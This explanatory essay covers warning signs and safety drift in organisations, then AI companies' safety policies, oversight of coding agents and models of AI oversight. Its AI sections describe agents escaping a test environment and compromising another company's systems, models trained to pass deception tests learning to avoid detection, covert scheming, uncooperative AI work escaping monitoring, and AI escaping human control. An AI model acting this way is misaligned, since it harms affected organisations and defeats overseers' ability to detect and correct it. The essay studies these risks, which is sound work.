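Some scientists have looked for a warning sign that can be detected without knowing what is going wrong. Many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point, an effect called critical slowing down. A marble in a steep bowl quickly rolls back to the bottom after a push. If the bowl gradually flattens, the marble takes longer to return, and eventually a small push sends it over the edge.

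A simple model shows what to look for. Let *x*ₜ be how far a system is from its normal state in week *t*, and let

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *φx*ₜ + a random shock,

where *φ* is the share of a disturbance that remains a week later. If *φ* is 0.5, half of the disturbance has gone after one week. If *φ* is 0.9, that takes between six and seven weeks. The variance of *x*, a measure of how widely it fluctuates, is proportional to 1/(1 − *φ*²), so it becomes about four times as large when *φ* rises from 0.5 to 0.9. An observer who sees each week resemble the last more closely, with wider swings, has some reason to think that a tipping point is near.

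*Early-Warning Signals for Critical Transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) reviews the theory behind these signals and its possible uses in ecology, climate and finance. Experiments have since found the signals in living systems. *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point Leading to Population Collapse* (Dai, Vorselen and colleagues, 2012) reports that yeast populations grown under increasingly harsh conditions fluctuated more widely and more slowly as they approached collapse.

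An organisation in decline might also recover more slowly from disruptions. If a maintenance department now takes ten weeks to clear the extra work after each shutdown, up from two weeks five years ago, it has lost much of its spare capacity. As in Rudolph and Repenning's simulation, a smaller shock could then cause it to collapse.

The method needs far more data than most organisations have. With 24 monthly measurements and a true *φ* of 0.5, the estimate could easily fall between about 0.15 and 0.85, so a manager could not tell a healthy department from one in serious trouble. More months of data help only if the department stays much the same, but organisations keep changing their staff, equipment and ways of counting.

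Staff can also hide a slowdown in recovery by working longer hours, which may clear the backlog as quickly as before until they are exhausted. A large shock can overwhelm a department that was nowhere near its tipping point. Many declines involve no slowdown at all. For example, a relief valve that has rusted shut does not affect how quickly a plant recovers from everyday problems.

Researchers can also fool themselves by studying only systems that collapsed. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, showed that systems that collapse by chance can display the same statistical patterns beforehand as systems approaching a tipping point. Critical slowing down remains a speculative way to forecast an organisation's collapse, but recovery time is still worth recording, because a department that takes longer and longer to catch up has a problem whether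 or not a tipping point is near.

### Setting a trigger in advance

Warning signs are often ambiguous, so people under pressure can usually find a harmless explanation for each one, as NASA's managers did with the shuttle's damaged seals. An organisation can make this harder by deciding beforehand which results require action, what that action is and who must take it.

INSAG offered two rough rules. Under the first, a decline in "a few" of ten standard measures of plant performance, including unplanned shutdowns, radiation doses and fuel reliability, is an early warning. Under the second, a plant may be in significant decline when it shows "more than a few" of 14 weaknesses found at troubled plants, such as poor training and rising human error. These rules are sensible but too vague to serve as triggers. The owner has to replace "a few" with a specific number, because otherwise a manager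 who is reluctant to act can always argue that the threshold has not been reached.

For frequent events, the owner can base that limit on how much the count varies by chance. If leaks happen independently at a steady average rate, the count in a given period typically varies by about the square root of the average. Texas City had 399 leaks in 2002, or about 33 a month, so chance would typically move the monthly count by about six. A limit three times that far above the average would be about 50. The monthly average in 2004 was 51, so the refinery would probably have crossed the limit in about half the months that year. Leaks tend to cluster, and better reporting can also raise the count, so crossing the limit should first lead to an investigation.

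This method fails where events are rare. For a small unit that averages four leaks a year, the same rule gives a limit of ten, so leaks could double to eight without crossing it. Even if the average stayed at four, chance alone would produce eight or more leaks in about one year in 20. A unit like this needs a trigger based on something it can measure more often, such as equipment test results.

Reports can also lag behind events because many companies average their monthly figures over the past 12 months. If the number of leaks suddenly doubles, the average rises by only about 8 per cent in the first month and takes six months to show half of the increase. A trigger should therefore use recent figures as well as the 12-month average.

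For unfinished repairs and other corrective work, the IAEA suggests an index that starts at 100:

index = 100 × √(quantity index × time index).

The quantity index compares the number of open actions with the number at the start, and the time index does the same for their average age. If the number stays the same but the average age rises by 37.5 per cent, the combined index rises to 117. An owner could, for example, require a review at 115 and stop taking on non-essential work at 130.

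A weakness of the index is that it can be low even when the number of open actions has risen. In the fifth month of the guide's own example, open actions have risen from 30 to 40, but the index is only 88 because most of them are recent. Staff could be finding more problems and fixing them quickly, or they could have marked old actions as closed without completing them while new problems appear. A trigger should use the number and age of open actions separately as well as the combined index, and somebody should inspect a sample of the closed actions.

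Because false alarms will be common, the first response to a bad figure should be limited, such as having an outside engineer spend two days checking the equipment behind it. More disruptive responses, such as running at lower output or shutting down, should follow only if the check confirms a problem or the plant refuses to allow it. People are more likely to respect a trigger that usually leads to a two-day check than one that could close the plant by mistake.

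The US Navy restricts submarines that fall behind on inspections. An owner could similarly adopt a rule that a unit runs at reduced pressure if any test of a critical safeguard is more than 30 days late. The manager responsible for output should not be able to waive this rule. The head of safety could grant one extension, in writing and with an end date, which would allow for a genuine difficulty without allowing a string of waivers like the one that preceded the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

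The completion rate at Texas City fell after BP stopped paying managers bonuses for it, which suggests that the bonuses had helped keep it up. But such bonuses also reward people for marking unfinished work as finished, so whoever checks the figures should not receive one.

Some decisions should prompt a review before any indicator changes. The CSB recommended that federal rules require companies to examine the safety effects of mergers, staffing changes and budget cuts in advance, as they already must for changes to equipment. In March 2025 the recommendation was still open, and the CSB considered the government's response unacceptable. A company can adopt the practice before the law requires it. For each cut, it would write down which tests, repairs and training depend on the money or staff, and what result would lead it to reverse the decision.

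Missing information should count as a bad result, as it does in the Navy's programme. Otherwise a plant could avoid every alarm by stopping its measurements.

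## The argument applied to AI and the long future

The companies that build the most capable AI models write many of their own safety rules. They choose the tests a new model must pass and the protections it must have, and they can change both. Barkett and colleagues argue that these companies are prone to let these rules weaken for the same reasons NASA and Boeing did. Their September 2026 paper is the fullest application of the argument to AI, and it proposes a way to test the argument.

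### Four mechanisms

Production pressure in AI comes from a handful of companies competing to release the best model, and from the rivalry between the United States and China. A safety test that might delay a release starts to look like an obstacle. Staff who want to wait then have to show that a model is dangerous, just as Thiokol's engineers had to show that launching Challenger was unsafe the night before it flew.

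Barkett and colleagues use the term "false assurance from prior success" for treating an uneventful record as proof of safety. When a model passes its tests and causes no disaster, its developer gains confidence in both the model and the tests. But the next model can do more, so the record is weaker evidence of its safety than it would be for a machine that stayed the same.

Structural secrecy is Vaughan's term for when an ordinary division of labour keeps information from the people who need it, without anyone having to hide it. The researchers who find a worrying behaviour and the managers who approve a release may work in different departments with different goals.

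Independent oversight is also weak. AI companies define, run and enforce the tests meant to restrain them, and the expertise needed to judge a new model builds up mostly inside the company that made it. Boeing's employees did much of the FAA's checking under a similar arrangement, but they at least had fifty years of experience with the 737.

The evidence that these mechanisms are already at work is mostly indirect. For structural secrecy, the paper relies on safety researchers who resigned and said publicly that their employers put products first. Several of them were well placed to know, but people who resign in protest are not a fair sample of the staff. The paper also cites an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was still testing escaped their test environment and compromised another company's live systems. A safeguard failed, but that doesn't show that care had been falling,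 since a careful company could also underestimate a new model.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge limits to their comparison. Engineers could measure the damage to an O-ring, but nobody can measure a model's tendency to misbehave as directly. AI companies also employ large safety teams and discuss the danger far more openly than NASA, the NRC or Boeing did. It is also often unclear what would count as a departure from AI companies' standards, because the companies are still writing them, whereas burnt seals visibly departed from the shuttle's design.

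Training can also make faults harder to see. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former ExxonMobil engineer, describes tests that give a model a chance to deceive people in a simulated setting. If developers then train the model to pass those tests, it may learn to be honest, or it may learn to avoid getting caught, which would turn a visible fault into a latent one.

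### Do safety policies follow the evidence?

Barkett and colleagues suggest reading the companies' published safety policies in chronological order. If a company is learning, its revisions should follow new information about safety, and its thresholds should become more precise or stricter. If deviance is becoming normal, revisions should follow competitive events, the wording should loosen, and clauses about rivals should become more entrenched. They leave this test to future work.

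Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has the most detailed public record. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund), the company published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first of its kind, in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar policies. Anthropic described the policy as a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, and it still used that wording in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). The table draws on the revision log in Anthropic (2026) and Williams and Freund's history of the policy.

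| Revision | Main changes | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Tests at least every six months instead of every three; a broader clause allowing weaker safeguards if a rival lacks equivalent ones | Looser |
| March 2025 | A new threshold for helping state weapons programmes; a more detailed threshold for automated AI research | Stricter |
| May 2025 | The security standard excludes more kinds of insider | Looser |
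| February 2026 | No implied promise to pause; new risk reports and published safety goals | Looser on promises, stricter on disclosure |
| April 2026 | A clearer AI research threshold; an oversight trust can request outside reviews | Stricter |
| May 2026 | A redefined threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Unclear |

In early December Anthropic (2026) still listed a version from July as the newest.

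The October 2024 change to Anthropic's testing schedule looks like drift at first sight. The company had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and the new policy allowed six months. Anthropic said that rushing made the tests worse, which is plausible. But models were improving quickly, so a longer interval also gave a dangerous ability more time to go unnoticed. A short extension would have covered the three-day delay.

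The May 2025 change is harder to explain as learning, because Anthropic narrowed the requirement in the same month it began applying the security standard to its models. Perhaps hardly any company could stop the insiders that the change excluded, but Anthropic gave no reason for the change in the log.

### The end of the pause commitment

The February 2026 rewrite drew the most attention because Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it could not make its models safe enough. Anthropic (2026) wrote that it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, and by the time a longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, more powerful models had arrived. Governments had also turned towards promoting AI, and it looked impossible for one company to achieve some of the strictest protections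 alone.

Anthropic also argued that if it paused while less careful developers carried on, it would fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research. It cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

Williams and Freund, who work on AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, worried that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because disclosing high risk in a report may not attract the scrutiny that breaking an explicit promise would. They also feared that other companies would weaken their own promises without offering anything in return. But they ended up more positive than they began, because they had never thought a pause likely and preferred honesty about that to a promise the company would not keep. Anthropic had also left its existing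 protections in place.

Other critics were harsher. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its word. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepts that readers could easily have got a different impression. Williams and Freund think Anthropic should have corrected that impression.

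The history of that reservation fits the pattern Barkett and colleagues predict. In 2023 it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024 Anthropic extended it to any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In 2026 rivals' behaviour became a main reason for rewriting the policy, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Tying commitments to rivals' behaviour can also raise standards, since Anthropic now promises to try to match a rival's safeguards if they are better and cost about the same.

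Still, this is a poor example of what Vaughan calls normalisation of deviance. NASA's managers had stopped seeing the burnt seals as abnormal, whereas Anthropic announced what it was giving up and defended the decision. Rasmussen's account of organisations under economic pressure fits the case better.

### The threshold for automated research

A less famous change looks more like the shuttle's moving limits. According to Williams and Freund, one of Anthropic's thresholds until February 2026 was a model's ability to do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely. Crossing it would have obliged Anthropic to explain in writing, in detail, how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing the wrong goals. On 10 February the company judged that its newest model had not crossed the threshold, but said that a crossing was becoming hard to rule out. Two weeks later it replaced the threshold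 with a higher one, for AI that doubles the pace of progress, and dropped the obligation.

Anthropic had respectable reasons for changing the threshold. The old one required a subjective judgement, and the company published a report on the risk of sabotage by the new model anyway. But a company that changes a limit when it is close to reaching it will find it hard to convince outsiders that the old limit was wrong.

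The new threshold soon caused a similar difficulty. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company wrote in the private version of the same report that the speed-up plausibly did exceed two. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, read both versions and calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but concluded that the models had plausibly crossed the threshold already. METR's earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) had criticised the company for overlooking how much AI could accelerate research before automating it completely.

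METR also made its own estimate, which Mowshowitz (2026) summarises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* as progress at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot check this estimate properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

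Five days after METR published, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it relied on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the policy allows the company to meet the threshold by either observing or expecting the required pace. A threshold that includes expected progress gives earlier warning than one based only on observed progress.

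The August report resembles the one-page chart on the shuttle's seals, which left out the engineers' worry about cold. The important difference is that an outside reviewer saw the private version and publicly disagreed. Anthropic's later admission may also support one of its arguments for rewriting the policy, which was that developers are less willing to declare that they have crossed a threshold when doing so triggers burdensome requirements. Under the new policy, crossing this threshold mainly commits Anthropic to pursuing its published safety goals, which makes the admission easier but also less consequential.

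Some of those goals have led to real work. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), in October the company finished an automated system for finding weaknesses in its biological-weapons safeguards, almost three months early. Anthropic itself judges whether it has met most of these goals, including this one.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Other developers have tied their policies to what rivals do. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised to announce any change. In February 2025 Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others adopted them too.

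In 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers it tracks under its framework, while Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own that September. The two companies faced much the same competition, so differences in judgement probably explain some of the changes companies make to their frameworks.

These revisions are too few for a statistical test, and AI companies release models so often that almost every change comes soon after some competitive event. A fair test would list the safety findings and competitive events in advance, then ask people who did not know the dates to rate each revision as stricter or looser. Judging by its record, Anthropic seems to have become more precise and more open about risk while promising less about when it would stop.

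### Watching AI agents

How closely users watch an AI system shows more directly than a written policy whether they stay careful as they get used to it. Coding agents, which write and run software on a user's computer, normally ask permission before risky steps, but users can let them go ahead without asking. In early 2026 Anthropic reported that new users of its agent, Claude Code, approved every action automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent among people who had used it for hundreds of sessions.

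This may be because users grew less careful when nothing went wrong. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, against 5 per cent for new users. Many of them may have stopped approving each step and started watching for trouble instead. That could be safer, because people who have to approve dozens of harmless requests in a row soon stop reading them. The figures do not show who caught more mistakes, and people who stay with a tool for hundreds of sessions may have differed from other users from the start. An employer could proof-test the supervision by planting a few harmless errors and counting how many users notice.

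AI companies' own staff could have the same problem. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes six outside reviewers' examination of Google DeepMind's published argument that one of its models lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. The reviewers worried, among other things, that a company could come to rely too heavily on AI and drift, leaving weaknesses in its safeguards that a later model might exploit. Employees who hand over to AI the work that taught them how the safeguards operate may no longer understand them well enough to notice a fault.

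The reviewers identified this danger by thinking through possible routes to harm, not by measuring it. The nearest clinical evidence, the colonoscopy study, is weak. The reviewers' advice is still useful. They wanted the company to say how long its argument remained valid and which observations would overturn it, because developers keep trying to give models some of the abilities that models must lack for the argument to hold.

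### EleutherAI's model of oversight

EleutherAI, an AI research group, has built a mathematical model of whether oversight can keep up as AI does more of the work of building AI. The model divides that work into two pools. Cooperative work makes future systems easier to oversee and correct, while uncooperative work makes this harder. Each pool tends to reproduce itself, because new systems inherit much from old ones. Cooperative systems also produce some uncooperative work by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage.

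A stripped-down version shows how this works. Let *u* be the uncooperative share of the work, *k* the rate of leakage, and *O* the fraction of uncooperative work that people find and fix. If both pools reproduce equally well, and all the fixed work becomes cooperative, the next generation's share is

*u′* = (1 − *O*)[*k*(1 − *u*) + *u*].

After many generations it settles at

*u* = *k*(1 − *O*) / [1 − (1 − *k*)(1 − *O*)].

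These results use made-up values:

| Fraction found and fixed | Final uncooperative share with 5% leakage | With 10% leakage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 31% | 47% |
| 30% | 10% | 19% |
| 50% | 5% | 9% |

Without repair, even a tiny leak eventually moves most of the work into the uncooperative pool, because none flows back. Regular repair keeps the pool's share down, but it has to continue for as long as the leak does.

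In the full model, the fraction that people fix also changes:

*O* = *s* / (*s* + *b* + *e*).

*s* stands for known problems that people have fixed, *b* for known problems not yet fixed, and *e* for ways misbehaviour escapes notice. People and cooperative AI add to the known problems and fix them. Uncooperative AI adds to *e*. Ordinary growth does too, because larger and more automated systems are harder to monitor. Monitoring that doesn't improve therefore falls behind. EleutherAI measures time by growth in AI labour rather than in years, and holds human labour constant.

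On EleutherAI's central estimates, the share of AI systems that are uncooperative starts at 5 per cent and settles at about 25 per cent. EleutherAI treats anything over 10 per cent as high risk, though it calls that threshold somewhat arbitrary. The share passes 10 per cent about 1.4 years after AI contributes as much as people do to building AI. It stays just below 10 per cent if leakage is half the estimate, if uncooperative systems reproduce about 30 per cent less effectively, or if detection and repair are three to six times better than assumed.

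The decline in this model is smooth, with no single moment at which people lose control, but it can be quick. In simulations where the share ended above 20 per cent, the fastest quarter crossed that level within about five months of AI matching human labour. Measured misbehaviour usually rises during the decline, but it is an unreliable warning because every safe path has a dangerous one that looks almost the same.

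Much of this depends on weak evidence. The model treats all misbehaviour as if it reproduced itself, which EleutherAI acknowledges is not true today. It holds leakage and several other rates constant, which is partly why the decline is smooth. It also leaves out how people would respond, and a company or government that saw a quarter of AI work going wrong would probably spend more on fixing it. One prediction has some support: in Anthropic's published results, newer audits found more misbehaviour in the same AI model. This suggests that older checks missed things, but it hardly tests the forecast of 25 per cent. The model is more useful for showing which quantities researchers should try to measure than for forecasting.

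### Could safeguards make the failure worse?

EleutherAI's results suggest spending more on safety. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne offer a philosophical argument that this could backfire. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher and so fall further, so it would be kinder to refuse. Likewise, if a serious AI failure is certain, and failures get worse as AI grows more powerful, a safeguard that postpones the first failure also makes it worse.

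The argument depends heavily on that certainty. Suppose AI passes through three stages, in which a failure would do 1, 10 and 100 units of harm respectively, and the first failure ends development. Suppose also that poor safeguards have a 50% chance of failing at each stage, and good ones a 10% chance.

| Assumption | Average harm with poor safeguards | Average harm with good safeguards |
|---|---|---|
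| AI may get through all three stages | 15.5 | 9.1 |
| Failure by the third stage is certain | 28 | 82 |

Good safeguards reduce the harm in the first case, because AI then has a 73 per cent chance of never failing, but they nearly triple the harm in the second, because they only delay the failure until it does the most damage.

Cappelen and colleagues argue that optimists who think failure is avoidable need safety to improve faster than the danger grows. In the example, the harm grows tenfold at each stage, so the chance of failure would have to fall more than tenfold each time to reduce the expected harm. They doubt that people can manage this indefinitely, because every safeguard depends on fallible people or devices, near-perfect reliability is much harder to achieve than good reliability, and even if safety keeps pace with danger on average, it will sometimes fall behind. Flying became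 about 39 times safer over half a century, but the harm one crash could do grew fairly little in that time.

Others would try to limit the damage when a failure comes. Cappelen and colleagues accept that this can work. They give the example of handles fixed to the rock, which make a climber less likely to fall and give a falling climber something to grab. But they expect a very powerful AI to do damage faster than people could contain it, and some harm, such as loss of life, cannot be undone.

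Another reply is that people learn from failures, and may learn more from a big one. Cappelen and colleagues respond that the same reasoning applies again to each new climb. Smaller accidents do seem to teach a good deal, since the loss of one submarine was enough to change the US Navy. That somewhat supports their argument, but people can also learn from near misses and deliberate tests, which don't require anyone to withhold a safeguard.

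The most convincing objection is that the first failure is the wrong thing to measure. Suppose a terrorist plans to attack a village, then a town, then a city, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack larger, but it is plainly right because fewer people die in total. Cappelen and colleagues discuss this case and concede that such situations are complicated, but they reply that an early disaster might prevent a later one, or that AI that seems safe might attract more money and reach a dangerous level sooner.

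They present the argument partly as a puzzle, but exempt ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, because sterilising does not make the instruments more dangerous over time. The argument applies best to safeguards that let a hazard grow while they are in place, as solar geoengineering would, and so have to last as long as the hazard does.

### How long care has to last

Failure also becomes more likely the longer people have to stay careful. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, expects that they will have to indefinitely. He thinks that AI will spread to many developers, as earlier powerful technologies did, and that some of them will be reckless or malicious, so better methods for making AI follow its operators' intentions would leave much of the danger in place. He points out that nuclear weapons already work as their owners intend, and that the risk of nuclear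 war remains because of institutions. He would put more effort into government expertise, transparency and preparation for disasters.

Some of Casper's critics expect a decisive period lasting a few decades at most. In their view, AI far more capable than people will either escape human control or help people overcome most of the coordination problems that now look permanent. Today's institutional weaknesses would matter much less after that. Casper doubts that human institutions will give way so completely, and worries that people could use the idea of a decisive moment to justify harmful actions. Another critic objects that he treats technical and institutional work as rivals, even though inspectors can enforce good laboratory containment only after someone has invented it. Casper says he doesn't object to technical solutions, only to how much of the leading companies' attention they take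 up.

The chance of a permanent lapse depends heavily on the length of the period. At the 0.5 per cent yearly risk that Hartzmark and Shue assumed for geoengineering, it is about 14 per cent over 30 years and 63 per cent over 200. But even a short period is dangerous if the yearly risk is high. At 5 per cent a year, the chance over 30 years would be 79 per cent. Even if Casper's critics are right about the timing, institutions would have to work unusually well for those few decades, and EleutherAI's model suggests that the handover to AI would need managing throughout.

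### Institutions that do not forget

AI might also help people stay careful for much longer than they have so far. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it technically possible for an institution to pursue the same goals for millions of years. They use AGI to mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They do not claim that anyone is likely to build such an institution.

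Safeguards often lapse because experienced people retire, forget or get used to a danger. An institution run by AI could keep copies of a trained system in many places and preserve them exactly with error-correcting codes, which detect and repair damaged data. If such a system had been trained to make Fogbank, a material used in American nuclear warheads, it could still have made it decades after the workers retired. But like the engineers who restarted production, it might not have been able to explain why the process had worked, or why it failed when an impurity it depended on disappeared.

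A perfect copy of an AI system can still change once it learns from new experience. Finnveden and colleagues suggest restarting an unaltered copy to judge important decisions, testing the working systems often, and letting many copies vote. If nine copies each make a wrong judgement 5 per cent of the time, independently, the majority will be wrong in only about one case in 30,000. But copies of the same system are unlikely to err independently. If a shared fault misleads all nine in 1 per cent of cases, voting cannot bring the error rate below 1 per cent. Finnveden and colleagues partly recognise this, since they would give the copies slightly different backgrounds and recommend voting only against drift that is effectively random.

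The proposal also assumes that developers can give AI the intended goals, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. To last for millions of years, the institution would need the support of most of the world's economic and military powers, and it might have to watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building weapons or a rival.

The larger danger is that an institution designed never to drift would preserve its mistakes along with its skills. In Japan before Fukushima, such an institution might have kept the belief that the plants were safe as well as the engineering knowledge. Finnveden and colleagues warn that a stable institution with badly chosen, inflexible values could threaten humanity's whole future, though they add that some stability may be necessary to protect things like democracy. An institution could make only some duties permanent. For example, it could always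 require tests of its safeguards but let people change the tests, which is roughly how the US Navy has run its submarine programme.
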